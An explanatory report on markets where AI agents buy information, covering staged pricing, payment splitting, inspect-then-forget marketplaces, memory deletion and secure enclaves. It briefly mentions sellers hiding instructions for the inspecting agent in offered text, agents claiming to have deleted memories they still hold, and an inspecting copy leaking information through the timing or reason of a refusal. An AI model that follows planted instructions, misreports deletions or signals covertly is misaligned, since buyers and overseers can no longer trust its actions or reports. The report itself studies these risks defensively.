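Suppose that when the program is faulty, the seller tells the buyer so for free five times out of six. In all other cases it asks for 80 cents to reveal the truth. A worried buyer expects to be asked for money 50% of the time (40% when the program is sound and 10% when it is faulty), and an optimistic buyer 66.7% of the time. Both find the answer worth 80 cents when asked, so on average the worried buyer pays 40 cents and the optimistic buyer 53.3. The seller earns about 46.7 cents per buyer. In the original example, optimistic buyers can pay the 53.3 cents outright, which earns the seller the same.

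The stages work because buyers with different evidence expect to pay different amounts for the same offer. If the buyers' private knowledge were unrelated to whether the program was faulty, a single payment would work just as well. The scheme also relies on the seller to follow the announced odds. A dishonest seller could hide every fault and ask for 80 cents each time, and a buyer who dealt with that seller only once couldn't tell.

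Agents often have spending limits, which are another reason to sell in stages. According to *Selling Information Through Consulting* (2019), when the seller can't see the buyer's budget, no scheme with a single round of payment can be optimal, even if the buyer's private knowledge is unrelated to the seller's information.

A seller can also use stages to exploit a disagreement with the buyer about the odds. *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a manager who must decide whether to update a firewall. The right choice is worth 1, and the manager is 90% sure which choice that is, so a definite answer is worth 0.1 to the manager. The seller thinks the odds are even. It first offers a free test that either proves the manager right or leaves the manager at 50–50. At 50–50, a definite answer is worth 0.5 to the manager, and the seller asks that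 price.

The manager thinks there is a 20% chance of ending up at 50–50, so expects to pay 0.1 on average. The seller puts that chance at 5/9 and expects to earn 5/18, or about 0.28. When both start from the same beliefs and neither has private evidence, selling in stages does not raise the seller's revenue. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez conclude that banning free samples can make buyers better off. An agent that is overconfident about what it already knows could pay far more than it planned.

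In Ventirozos and Shardlow's used-car example, buying evidence in stages mainly saves money, because the buyer stops as soon as one fact rules the car out, such as a record that an insurer wrote it off. The three stages cost £0.25, £1.50 and £20. If each of the two cheap stages ruled out half of the remaining cars, the buyer would spend an average of £6 per car, compared with £21.75 for all the evidence. For a replacement engine belt costing £15 to £35, Ventirozos and Shardlow suggest spending only pennies, such as £0.03 for a profile of the supplier's reputation and £0.05 for a certificate of materials and origin.

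Babaioff and colleagues prove their result only for a single seller who follows the rules. Ventirozos and Shardlow report no experiment and describe their claims about efficiency and competition as hypotheses. They also leave aside the possibility that sellers will withhold unfavourable evidence. This is a serious gap because the owner of a written-off car, for example, has little reason to sell the record of the write-off.

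### Charging by the call, by subscription or by result

An agent may need one paragraph from a newspaper or one figure from a research service, and only once. *AI is consuming human knowledge* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a monthly subscription is the wrong way to charge for this. People never adopted tiny payments, partly because they don't want to make hundreds of small purchasing decisions a day, but agents can make thousands. At the average published price of 3.3 cents a call, a $20 subscription costs as much as about 600 calls. An agent that asks many sellers one question each will rarely make that many calls to any one seller.

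Sellers can have good reason to prefer subscriptions, because bundling evens out differences in how much buyers value each report. If one agent values two reports at 8 and 2 cents, and another values them at 2 and 8, selling the reports separately earns at most 16 cents, while selling them together for 10 cents earns 20. The danger is that one subscriber may fetch answers for a thousand other agents that haven't paid.

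Charging per report gives sellers a reason to keep the buyer coming back. In Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson's model, brokers earn money only while the buyer is searching, so they may gain by making their reports less informative. Competition doesn't reliably solve this. When searching is expensive, competition leaves the buyer better off than a monopoly would, but reduces the total gain that the buyer and brokers share.

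A seller that charges per token may also choose how many tokens to use by default. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sells reasoning this way to a user who can accept the default, change it or leave. In this model, the default affects how much reasoning the user buys only if the user values the convenience of not changing it. Software can change a setting with almost no effort, so an inflated default should matter less to an agent than to a person. But the agent must predict how many tokens its task needs, and the models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested did this poorly.

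Paying by result shifts some of the risk to the seller. Suppose the patching agent pays 17.5 cents for an answer that proves right and nothing for one that proves wrong. A seller who is right 80% of the time averages 14 cents per answer, and keeps 6 if its work costs 8. On a yes-or-no question, a seller who guesses at random averages 8.75 cents with almost no costs, so guessing is more profitable than working. To prevent this, the seller would also have to lose something when it is wrong, such as a deposit. On a question with 100 equally likely answers, guessing would earn less than a fifth of a cent. Both sides must also be able to observe the result. If the agent never deploys the patch, it may not find out where the bug was.

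### Comparing prices in data marketplaces

Sellers can also base their price on what similar products cost, as estate agents do with houses. Sun and colleagues consider this the most workable approach for data, but products are hard to compare because marketplaces describe and classify them differently. To make comparison easier, Sun's team collected listings for 16,147 data products from nine marketplaces, including AWS Data Exchange, Snowflake, Datarade and several Chinese exchanges.

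| How the seller charges | Products | Share | Where most listed prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (free) | 6,706 | 42% | – |
| By negotiation | 4,510 | 28% | Not shown |
| By subscription | 2,854 | 18% | $100 to $100,000 a year |
| Once, for permanent access | 1,450 | 9% | $10 to $10,000 |
| Per use | 627 | 4% | $0.01 to $100 |

Fewer than a third of the products have a visible price above zero. Databricks and the Shanghai exchange show none, while the Zhejiang exchange shows one for 99% of its products. Charging per use is the least common pricing method among these products, though it is the usual one in markets for agents.

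Sun and colleagues trained models to predict a product's listed price from its title, description and other details, such as its category and how often the seller updates it, but not the names of the seller or marketplace. The best model explained 83% of the variation in prices on a logarithmic scale (an R² of 0.833). It was off by a factor of about 2.2 on average, so a typical estimate for a $1,000 product might be $450 or $2,200. When they trained on eight marketplaces and tested on Snowflake, the R² fell to 0.744. One model that did almost as well on Snowflake was off by a factor of about 4.5 on average.

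These scores probably overstate how well the models estimate the value of the data itself. The models' inputs include whether a price is for a year's subscription or a single use, which alone accounts for large price differences. The description was the most influential detail for every method of charging, so a seller might raise the estimated price just by rewriting the description. The prices are also asking prices, which may differ from what buyers pay after discounts.

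The models would be little help to a seller whose answers sell for about three cents, because they predict the logarithm of one dollar plus the price. On that scale, the difference between 3 cents and 30 cents is less than a third of the models' average error.

### Splitting one payment among several sources

An answer may draw on several sources, and a single payment then has to be divided among them. Wagman expects software to make such divisions automatically, but somebody still has to choose the shares. A common proposal is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. To calculate it, one adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much each source raises the value of the answer when it joins. The source's share is the average of these amounts:

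share of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier sources and *i*) − *v*(earlier sources)],

where *v* is the value of the answer that a given set of sources supports.

Suppose a buyer pays 24 cents for an answer that draws on sources A, B and C. A and B overlap heavily, so each is worth 15 cents alone, but together they are worth only 18 cents. C covers different material and always adds 6 cents.

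| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The shares add up to the full 24 cents. A simpler rule would pay each source the value the answer would lose without it. A and B would get 3 cents each and C would get 6, which leaves half of the payment unassigned.

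The Shapley value's weakness is that the owner of a source can often raise their share by copying it. If A's owner registers the same data under a second name, the 12 cents of value that A and B have in common is divided among three names instead of two. A's owner then gets 11 cents in total and B's owner gets 7. If A's owner uses ten names, they get 13.9 cents and B's owner gets 4.1, although the buyer has learned nothing more.

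Copying a source can also reduce its owner's share when sources are useful only in combination. If A and C are worth nothing separately and 24 together, each gets 12. If A's owner adds a copy, C's share rises to 16 and A's owner gets only 8 in total, because C is still essential but either copy of A can replace the other.

A marketplace could merge identical files before calculating each seller's share of the payment, but a seller that copied a file can get round this by rewording it. Paying less to sources that resemble one another would deter copying, but it would also penalise a seller that had collected the same facts independently.

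The calculation can also be expensive. Twenty sources form more than a million combinations, and valuing each one may require producing the answer again. Randomly sampling the orders in which sources are added reduces the work, but for a three-cent answer even a few dozen reruns could cost more than the payment. Sun and colleagues note that theoretical schemes for pricing data, including those that use the Shapley value, lack testing against real marketplace prices.

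## Letting the buyer's agent inspect and then forget

A principal can inspect information without keeping it by starting a separate copy of its agent, giving it the question and a budget, and letting it read what a seller offers. If the copy decides to buy, the principal pays and keeps the text. If it declines, the principal or the marketplace deletes the copy and everything it has read. A research agent could find out this way that a three-cent answer concerns the wrong battery factory, and the seller could still charge for that answer because the agent would not have kept it.

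### From a memory drug to a game

*Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic* (johnswentworth, 2024), a LessWrong post, discusses sedatives that temporarily stop people from forming new long-term memories. In a comment, johnswentworth described a human version of inspecting and forgetting, in which a negotiator takes the drug, hears the other side's private information, and records a message telling their future self whether to accept the deal. johnswentworth doubted that this had much immediate practical value, but Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir replied that "it solves IP rights entirely".

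Several commenters warned that the drugs are dangerous. Another pointed out that people whose brain damage stops them forming new memories can still get better at a skill they practise, so a drug may block one kind of memory and leave others. Similarly, software that stores its memories in several places may erase some and keep others.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) develops this idea in game theory, which usually assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. The paper adds an imaginary pill, X, that makes a player forget chosen facts. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see them take it.

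In their game for Arrow's paradox, the seller knows which of four states the world is in, and the buyer must choose between actions A and B. A is right in state 1 and B is right in state 2. In states 3 and 4 the buyer's choice makes no difference, but a third party would value knowing which of the two it is. The seller reveals the state, and the buyer then either pays and remembers it or refuses and forgets it. After refusing, the buyer still knows the rules of the game and that it took the pill and refused.

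Suppose the right action is worth 10 cents in states 1 and 2. A buyer who refuses and then guesses is right half the time and expects to earn 5 cents, so in those states it does better to pay any price below 5 cents. In states 3 and 4 it refuses, and it can't pass the seller's secret on to the third party. Without the pill, the buyer would refuse in every state and keep the information without paying.

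Schlegel and Sun also tell this as a spy story, in which an American agent offers the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays through an intermediary and checks the list. If it rejects the list, it gets its money back only after taking the pill to forget the names. If it accepts, it can make the spy take the pill, so that the spy can't sell the names to anyone else. If sellers forgot what they sold, buyers could more easily trust that a sale was exclusive.

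A seller can profit from forgetting its customers. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a customer visits a shop on two days and values the product at the same amount each day. That amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. A shop that remembers the customer charges 30 cents on the first day. On the second, it charges 60 cents if the customer bought and 30 cents if not. Customers anticipate this, so only those who value the product at 60 cents or more buy on the first day, and the shop earns an average total of 45 cents over the two days. A shop that can't recognise the customer charges 50 cents each day and earns an average total of 50 cents.

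### How the Information Bazaar works

Rahaman and colleagues had already built a marketplace on this principle, the simulation they call the Information Bazaar. A purchase runs as follows:

1. The buyer's agent posts a tender, which states a question and the most it may spend.
2. Sellers' agents search their documents and reply with a limited number of quotes. Each quote contains the full text of a passage, its price and a score for how well it matches the question.
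3. The buyer's agent removes duplicates and keeps the 50 quotes with the highest scores. A small ranking model compares these passages with the question and keeps the best three.
4. A language model reads the three passages and their prices and decides which to buy, if any.
5. The sellers of the chosen passages receive their price. The buyer's agent erases the rest.
6. The agent drafts an answer from what it bought. If something is missing, it posts follow-up questions, which go through the same steps, and then works the results into the main answer.

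In step 4, the model decides by writing an argument between two characters, one who wants the best information and one who hates wasting money. Rahaman and colleagues call this debate prompting. They tested it by offering models two rewordings of the same passage, so buying both would be a mistake. GPT-3.5 consistently avoided the mistake only with debate prompting, while GPT-4 did well without it.

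The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models, most of them from 2023. Llama 2 (70B), an open-weight model, wrote questions that could each be answered from a particular passage, called the question's gold passage. The researchers filtered these questions down to 110. The price of a passage depended on how often other papers cited its first author, not on demand.

### What inspection changed

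One experiment offered each model the gold passage and two alternatives for 30 questions. The alternatives cost $10 each in market credits, and the price of the gold passage varied from $0 to $80. As that price rose, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the alternatives. Llama 2 tended to avoid the gold passage when it was very cheap, perhaps because the model treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

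The researchers then repeated the test but showed the models only the paper and section titles. The table gives the effect of inspection, in percentage points, compared with seeing titles alone.

| What the model bought | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +17.24 | +4.79 | +18.34 |
| The gold passage and others | +1.38 | +3.83 | −13.06 |
| Only others | −14.75 | −3.45 | −6.65 |
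| Nothing | −6.90 | −6.71 | +3.63 |

The first two rows together show how much more often a model got the gold passage at all, which is about 19 points for GPT-4 but only about 5 for Llama 2. Inspection mainly stopped Llama 2 from buying weaker passages alongside the right one. The changes in each column should sum to zero but are off by up to 3 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

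In other experiments, GPT-4 compared pairs of finished answers and judged which was better. Llama 2 agents wrote the answers with budgets of $10 to $200, in a market where a passage cost about $10 on average. Larger budgets produced better answers. For the same spending, agents that could inspect passages did better than agents that saw only titles, whose answers stopped improving at about $50.

To check GPT-4's verdicts, two people independently assessed 50 of the comparisons without knowing which agent wrote each answer. They agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other. GPT-4 also received a reference answer, which could come from GPT-4 itself, so its verdicts may favour answers that resemble its own.

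Rahaman and colleagues also prove a theorem that inspection never lowers a buyer's expected benefit, but they assume that reading an item can't make it look worse than its title did. Buyers inspect largely to find out when an item is worse than its title suggests. A simpler argument is that a buyer who inspects for free can always ignore what it read, so inspecting can't lower its expected benefit. Suppose three passages cost 3 cents each, one is worth 10 cents and the others nothing, and the titles don't show which is which. Buying all three gains the buyer 1 cent, while inspecting them and buying only the valuable one gains it 7 cents.

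The sellers in these experiments offered passages from real papers and had no chance to lie. The results therefore show that inspection helps an agent find relevant text, but not that it helps an agent detect false text. An invented answer about the right factory could read just as well as a true one.

### Biases in the buying agent

These results come from models released by 2023. Later work has mostly tested parts of the mechanism. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server for an extended version in which the inspecting agent can also buy information about the information on offer. Most of the newer evidence on how agents choose involves consumer goods with short descriptions.

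Rahaman and colleagues found that the order of the passages affected what the models bought. They showed each model three passages for each of 10 questions, in all six possible orders. Llama 2 favoured the last passage, GPT-4 was slightly biased against the last, and GPT-3.5 was strongly biased against the first.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), models chose among eight products in two rows. The paper's estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither telling the models to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain list of data made much difference. An update to Gemini reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

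*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for businesses. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. A buyer's agent that does this gains little from being able to inspect. The Bazaar avoids the problem by collecting quotes before it compares them. Agents can reduce order bias by reading the offers in several orders and buying what they choose most often, but trying all six orders of three offers takes six readings.

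Sellers can also write for the model that will inspect their goods. Allouah and colleagues had a seller's agent rewrite product descriptions using data on competitors' sales. One rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, six of the sentences and framings looked equally strong when prices were equal, with the model choosing the promoted product at least 95% of the time. But the premium needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest, a seller could charge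 about $121 for a $100 product and still be chosen half the time.

An information seller has more opportunity to persuade the inspecting agent, because the agent reads the whole product. A seller might even hide instructions to the agent in the text. In the Bazaar, sellers also supply the scores that decide which 50 quotes pass the first filter. This works in the simulation because every seller calculates the score the same way, but a dishonest seller could report a higher one.

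### What deletion leaves behind

An agent's claim to have forgotten something is poor evidence that it has. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that current models with long-term memory fail to delete information on request, even when they say they have. Removing the messages that match the request isn't enough, because later messages repeat or build on them.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested what an attacker with all of an agent's files and current encryption keys could recover. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When each record had its own key and that key was destroyed, the attacker still recovered 67, because the agent had copied the secrets into summaries and lists of facts. Old text can also survive in unused database pages, search indexes and backups. In mem0, a popular memory program,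 the delete command wrote the deleted text into a history table.

Their own system left the attacker with none of the secrets. It calculates the key for each new memory from the keys of everything the model could see while writing it. Destroying the key to one message therefore makes everything derived from that message unreadable, wherever the copies are. The drawback is that many innocent memories go too. If a memory draws on *f* messages and the user deletes a random fraction *p* of all messages, it survives with a probability of about

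(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If a memory is derived from 100 messages and each has a 1% chance of being deleted, the chance that none of them is deleted is about 37%. In the experiments, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

An agent that inspects goods in the middle of its other work could lose many of its notes each time it declines an offer. A separate copy that only inspects and doesn't write to shared memory avoids this. The copy may still leave traces elsewhere. *MNC* (2026) points out that messages between agents, requests to tools, and logs can reveal private facts that the final output doesn't. If the copy runs on a model provider's servers, the provider may also keep logs and cached prompts.

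Asking an agent what it remembers can be a useful test if there is something to compare the answer with. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had seen a made-up secret with a matched agent that had not. The researchers deleted the original record but deliberately left a summary containing the secret in the first agent's memory. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model, one direct question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. In another test, only separate parts of the secret remained, along with a public rule for combining them, and three small models rebuilt it in 62–99% of cases.

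A poor answer from the agent doesn't prove that the information is gone. *MemCut* (2026) reports that deleting the message that disclosed a fact made assistants 12 to 50 percentage points worse at recalling it, but 85–99% of the facts could still be recovered from what remained in their memory. Deleting further records, chosen with a language model's help, lowered this to 39–76%. These facts had left clues across many conversations, whereas an inspected passage normally arrives all at once and should be easier to remove.

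### What a purchase decision reveals

Even if the copy's memory is erased perfectly, the principal still sees whether it bought the answer. Suppose the patching agent sends a copy to inspect an answer that is 80% accurate and costs 10 cents. The copy buys the answer if it is "not in A", which saves an expected 28 cents, and declines if it is "in A", which would change nothing. The principal can therefore infer the answer in both cases, but the seller gets paid only half the time. The seller could raise the price to as much as 28 cents and earn 14 cents on average, though that would strengthen its incentive to report "not in A" falsely.

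A buyer can also exploit this deliberately. In Schlegel and Sun's game, the buyer could plan to refuse in state 1, pay in state 2, and choose A whenever it finds that it has refused. The pill makes it forget the state but not the plan, so it would always act correctly while paying in only one of the two states where the information matters to it.

The saving shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. Suppose the battery factory could have any one of eight equally likely suppliers, and the principal sends several copies of its agent with different instructions about when to buy. If the principal is to learn the supplier for certain, there can be only one supplier for which every copy refuses to buy. At least one copy must buy in the other seven cases, so the seller is paid seven times out of eight, compared with half the time for a yes-or-no answer.

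This protection disappears if one refusal can look different from another. A copy that can choose between declining as "too expensive" or "not relevant", or between replying quickly or slowly, can send its principal one free bit of information per inspection. Three inspections can then identify one of eight suppliers, and twenty can identify one of about a million possibilities.

A marketplace can limit the leak by letting the agent report only "buy" or "decline", releasing the decision at a fixed time, and restricting how often each principal may look. A principal can get around the last rule by using many names, but charging for each look works without identifying anyone. At half a cent per look, twenty looks cost 10 cents. The Bazaar also prevents leaks through follow-up questions by basing them only on passages the agent has bought.

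Hiding the computation doesn't prevent leaks through the model's output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore combines secure hardware with separate controls on what the model may reveal, whether word for word or in paraphrase.

### The cost of reading and the need for trust

Reading every offer can cost more than the information is worth. In the example with three passages, inspection left a gain of 7 cents. If reading a passage costs 0.4 cents, the gain falls to 5.8 cents. If there are 50 passages and only one is good, reading them all costs 20 cents. Even an agent that stops when it finds the good one spends about 10 cents on average and loses money. This is why the Bazaar uses a cheap ranking model before the expensive one. Sellers can add to the cost by sending many useless offers, unless the marketplace limits them or charges for each offer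 it passes on.

The inspection also requires trusting whoever runs the inspecting copy of the agent. The buyer could secretly keep the text, and the seller could falsify the verdict. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the marketplace controls the buyers' agents, but the marketplace's operator could then see every question and every text on offer, and could steer sales by changing the order in which agents see the quotes.

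*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) sets out conditions for a model that several parties can trust with their secrets. The environment the model runs in must keep outsiders from accessing the model and its intermediate results, prevent the model from retaining anything between uses, and enforce agreed rules about where information may go. The parties must also agree on the model and on what may go in and come out. Secure enclaves could enforce some of these conditions without a trusted operator.

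No storage system can undo every leak. Ameur and colleagues list three limits: information the model had already learned in training, the same information reaching the agent from another source, and anything that left the system before the deletion.

### A checklist for forgetting

A seller or marketplace can use these checks to judge whether an agent has really forgotten what it declined to buy:

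- Confirm that a separate copy did the inspecting, that it could not write to the main agent's memory, and that nobody will use its session to train a model.
- List every place the text could have gone, including logs, caches, tool requests, search indexes, backups and the model provider's records. Confirm deletion in each one.
- Delete everything the agent wrote while it could see the text, such as summaries and notes, even if the wording differs.
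- Check that the only thing to leave the inspection was "buy" or "decline", with no reasons, counteroffers or variation in timing.
- Count how many times the same principal may have looked, including under other names.
- Plant a unique made-up fact in the text. After deletion, question the agent and a matched agent that never saw the text, both directly and about separate parts of the fact. Read the full replies, because Saleh and colleagues found that an automatic scorer could miss a secret when the reply was in the wrong format.
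- Search the remaining files for the planted fact as well, using the keys that an intruder could obtain.
- Repeat the test enough times for a clean result to mean something. With no recoveries in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

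## Enforcing secrecy with secure hardware

A seller can't carry out most of those checks on a computer that the buyer or the marketplace controls. A secure enclave shifts much of the necessary trust to the company that made the processor.

The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program with a key that stays inside the chip. The machine's owner can start and stop the program but should see only scrambled data. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Intel is dropping SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

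### How an outsider checks which program is running

Before sending a secret, the seller needs evidence that it is going to the right program inside a real enclave. Remote attestation provides this evidence, typically as follows:

1. Both sides agree on a program and calculate its fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The processor loads the program and records the fingerprint of what it loaded.
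3. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave.
4. The seller sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The processor signs a report containing that number, the fingerprint and the public key.
5. The seller checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the fingerprint is the agreed one, and that the processor's own software is up to date.
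6. The seller encrypts the secret with the public key, so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes. It also doesn't limit what leaks through timing or network traffic, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out.

Remote attestation also doesn't establish which machine is at the other end. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

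Running a language model in an enclave can also be slow. In *Bilateral Protection*, a model with 8 billion parameters took 11.1 seconds per request in an enclave on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.41 seconds on a graphics chip with its own protection. If the slower machine rents for $1 an hour, ten requests cost about 3 cents, as much as the answer about the battery factory.

### The NDAI procedure

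Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose using an enclave as an "ironclad" non-disclosure agreement. Their example is an inventor seeking money from an investor, but the procedure suits any secret that an agent can evaluate by reading it:

1. The buyer and seller each decide whether to send an agent into the enclave. If either refuses, there is no sale.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller gives its agent the secret, or as much of it as the seller is willing to risk.
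3. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent.
4. The agents bargain over a price, and each then accepts or exits.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, or time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

Step 5 also needs a secure link to a payment system, which A402 is one attempt to provide. In step 3, the buyer's agent sees the whole secret, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would prove only the facts the agent had thought to ask about.

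Suppose an invention is worth 100 if the buyer invests in it, and the seller could earn a fraction *a* of that without the buyer. Without protection, the seller shows the buyer nothing because of the disclosure paradox. The seller then earns 100*a* and the buyer earns nothing.

Inside the enclave, the seller can show everything and still walk away with 100*a*. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents choose the price *P* by Nash bargaining, a standard rule that maximises the product of what each side gains over walking away:

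(*P* − 100*a*) × (100 − *P*).

The two gains always add up to 100 − 100*a*, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting *P* − 100*a* equal to 100 − *P* gives

*P* = 100 × (1 + *a*)/2.

If *a* is 0.2, the price is 60 and the buyer keeps 40. Without the enclave, the seller would get 20 and the buyer 0, so each side gains 40. A seller who could earn nothing alone would get 50. Someone selling an answer that only one buyer wants is probably in this position.

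The buyer might try to push the price down by giving its agent only 25 to spend, which is more than the 20 the seller would earn without a deal. But if the invention is divisible, the seller's agent can respond by offering only part of it. At the same 60% share, the buyer pays 25 for a part worth 41.7 to it. The seller earns another 11.7 from the rest, for a total of 36.7, and the buyer's gain falls from 40 to 16.7.

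The derivation assumes that the buyer's agent can tell a true answer from an invented one, and an enclave does not help the agent do this.

### Selling an idea without the hardware

A seller without an enclave can sometimes get more than 20. The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao described one way in *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994). An inventor with little money reveals the whole invention to one firm and can then threaten to tell the firm's rival.

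Suppose the invention is worth 100 to a firm that has it alone, but only 30 to each of two firms that share it. The first firm would lose 70 if its rival found out, so it has reason to pay for silence even though it already knows the invention. A seller's threat to share information doesn't work if the buyer has no rival, or if sharing the information wouldn't reduce its value, as with a currency conversion.

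Anton and Yao's *The Sale of Ideas* (2002) examines partial disclosure, in which the seller gives away part of an idea as evidence of what the rest is worth. Suppose the seller gives away 30 of the 100, and the two sides then price the remaining 70 by the same bargaining rule. The seller could earn 14 from that remainder alone, so the price is (14 + 70)/2 = 42, compared with 60 in the enclave. The buyer ends up with 58, which is the free 30 plus a gain of 28 on the purchase.

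The buyer also has to pay for the remainder without seeing it, so a seller with nothing more to offer could give away the same 30 and collect 42 for an empty file. The seller's wealth is therefore crucial in Anton and Yao's model, because a buyer is more likely to believe a seller who can stake money on the quality of the rest. An agent trading under a new name may have little to stake, so it has more to gain from an enclave than an established firm does.

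### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Stephenson and colleagues don't rely on a single enclave for valuable secrets. They propose dividing the secret among several providers so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it but fewer learn nothing. If *k* providers collude to steal a secret worth *ω*, each gains *ω*/*k* if they escape detection. If caught, each pays a penalty *C* in lost business and legal costs. Where *q* is the chance of detection, collusion doesn't pay as long as

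(1 − *q*) × *ω*/*k* ≤ *q* × *C*,

so the most valuable secret they can protect is worth

*k* × *q*/(1 − *q*) × *C*.

The main text of the paper prints this condition inconsistently, but the appendix works an example with five providers, any three of which can rebuild the secret. It sets the chance of detection at

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*γ*),

where *p* is the chance of catching one provider acting alone and *γ* describes how much more conspicuous a larger conspiracy is. With *p* at 0.5% and *γ* at 2, *q* is 1 − 0.995⁹, or 4.41%. The limit is then 3 × 0.0441/0.9559 = 0.138 times the penalty.

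To estimate the penalty, Stephenson and colleagues assume that a provider caught stealing loses all its future enclave business. They take industry revenue of $15 billion a year, a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, which makes the industry worth $37.5 billion. Each of the five providers would lose a fifth of that, $7.5 billion, if caught, so the limit is about $1.03 billion.

Much of that figure comes from setting *γ* at 2, which gives three colluding providers nine independent chances of being caught. If each provider adds only its own chance, *γ* is 1 and *q* falls to 1.49%. The limit is then 0.0455 times the penalty, or about $340 million. The 0.5% is also an assumption. Reducing it to 0.05%, with *γ* at 2, lowers the limit to about $100 million.

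Operators with less to lose can protect much less. Three operators who each stand to lose $10,000 can protect about $1,380 with *γ* at 2, or $455 with *γ* at 1. One such operator can protect only $50. The limit applies to everything a thief could take in one breach, so about 1,700 three-cent answers would reach the $50 limit.

If a secret is worth more than the limit, the seller can still reveal part of it. With a limit of 50 and an invention worth 100, the seller would sell half for 30 and earn 10 from the other half. That leaves the seller with 40 and the buyer with 20, which is better for both than no sale.

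### When agents make mistakes

Real agents will sometimes offer the wrong price. Stephenson and colleagues model a buyer's agent whose offer misses the right price by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −*E* to +*E*. To limit the losses, the seller's agent rejects any offer below the right price, and a budget cap stops the buyer's agent from paying more than the right price for the best possible secret.

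The cap protects the buyer least when a secret is nearly worthless. Suppose secrets are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and *a* is 0.2, so the right price is 60% of the value and the cap is 60. The buyer can't overpay for a secret worth 100. But its agent might pay 60 instead of 30 for a secret worth 50, a loss of 10, or 60 instead of 6 for a secret worth 10, a loss of 50.

A perfect agent would gain the buyer 20 on average. That average falls to zero when errors reach ±40 without a cap, or ±60 with the cap. With the cap, a buyer whose agent makes errors larger than ±60 should not take part.

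Stephenson and colleagues also analyze a case with errors of up to twice the cap. The buyer's average payoff is then (6 − 11*θ*)/24, where *θ* is the seller's share and the best secret is worth 1. This is positive only when *θ* is below 6/11, which requires *a* to be below about 0.09. If *a* is 0.2, the buyer would lose an average of 2.5 per negotiation on the 100-point scale.

The rejection rule is expensive even when errors are small, because the seller rejects the half of offers that are slightly too low. Take a secret worth 50, with a right price of 30 and errors of at most 2. The buyer completes half its deals at an average price of 31, for an average gain of 9.5. If it tells its agent to offer 2 more, it completes every deal at an average price of 32 and gains 18. Raising the offer doesn't work for very large errors. In the case with errors of up to twice the cap, a slight increase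 costs the buyer more than it gains.

All these figures depend on the errors being random. A buyer can correct a constant bias by telling its agent to offer less, but a seller may be able to create a bias by writing persuasively. If every seller convinced the agent that its secret was worth 100, the agent would pay 60 each time for secrets worth 50 on average. The cap would limit the average loss to 10 per purchase.

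### Published attacks on enclaves

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a series of attacks that let whoever runs a machine break the security of its enclave. Some, such as Battering RAM, announced by KU Leuven, require a small circuit board inside the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the set-up for another, *TEE.fail*, from second-hand equipment, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) have published the designs for the board they used in *DDRop*.

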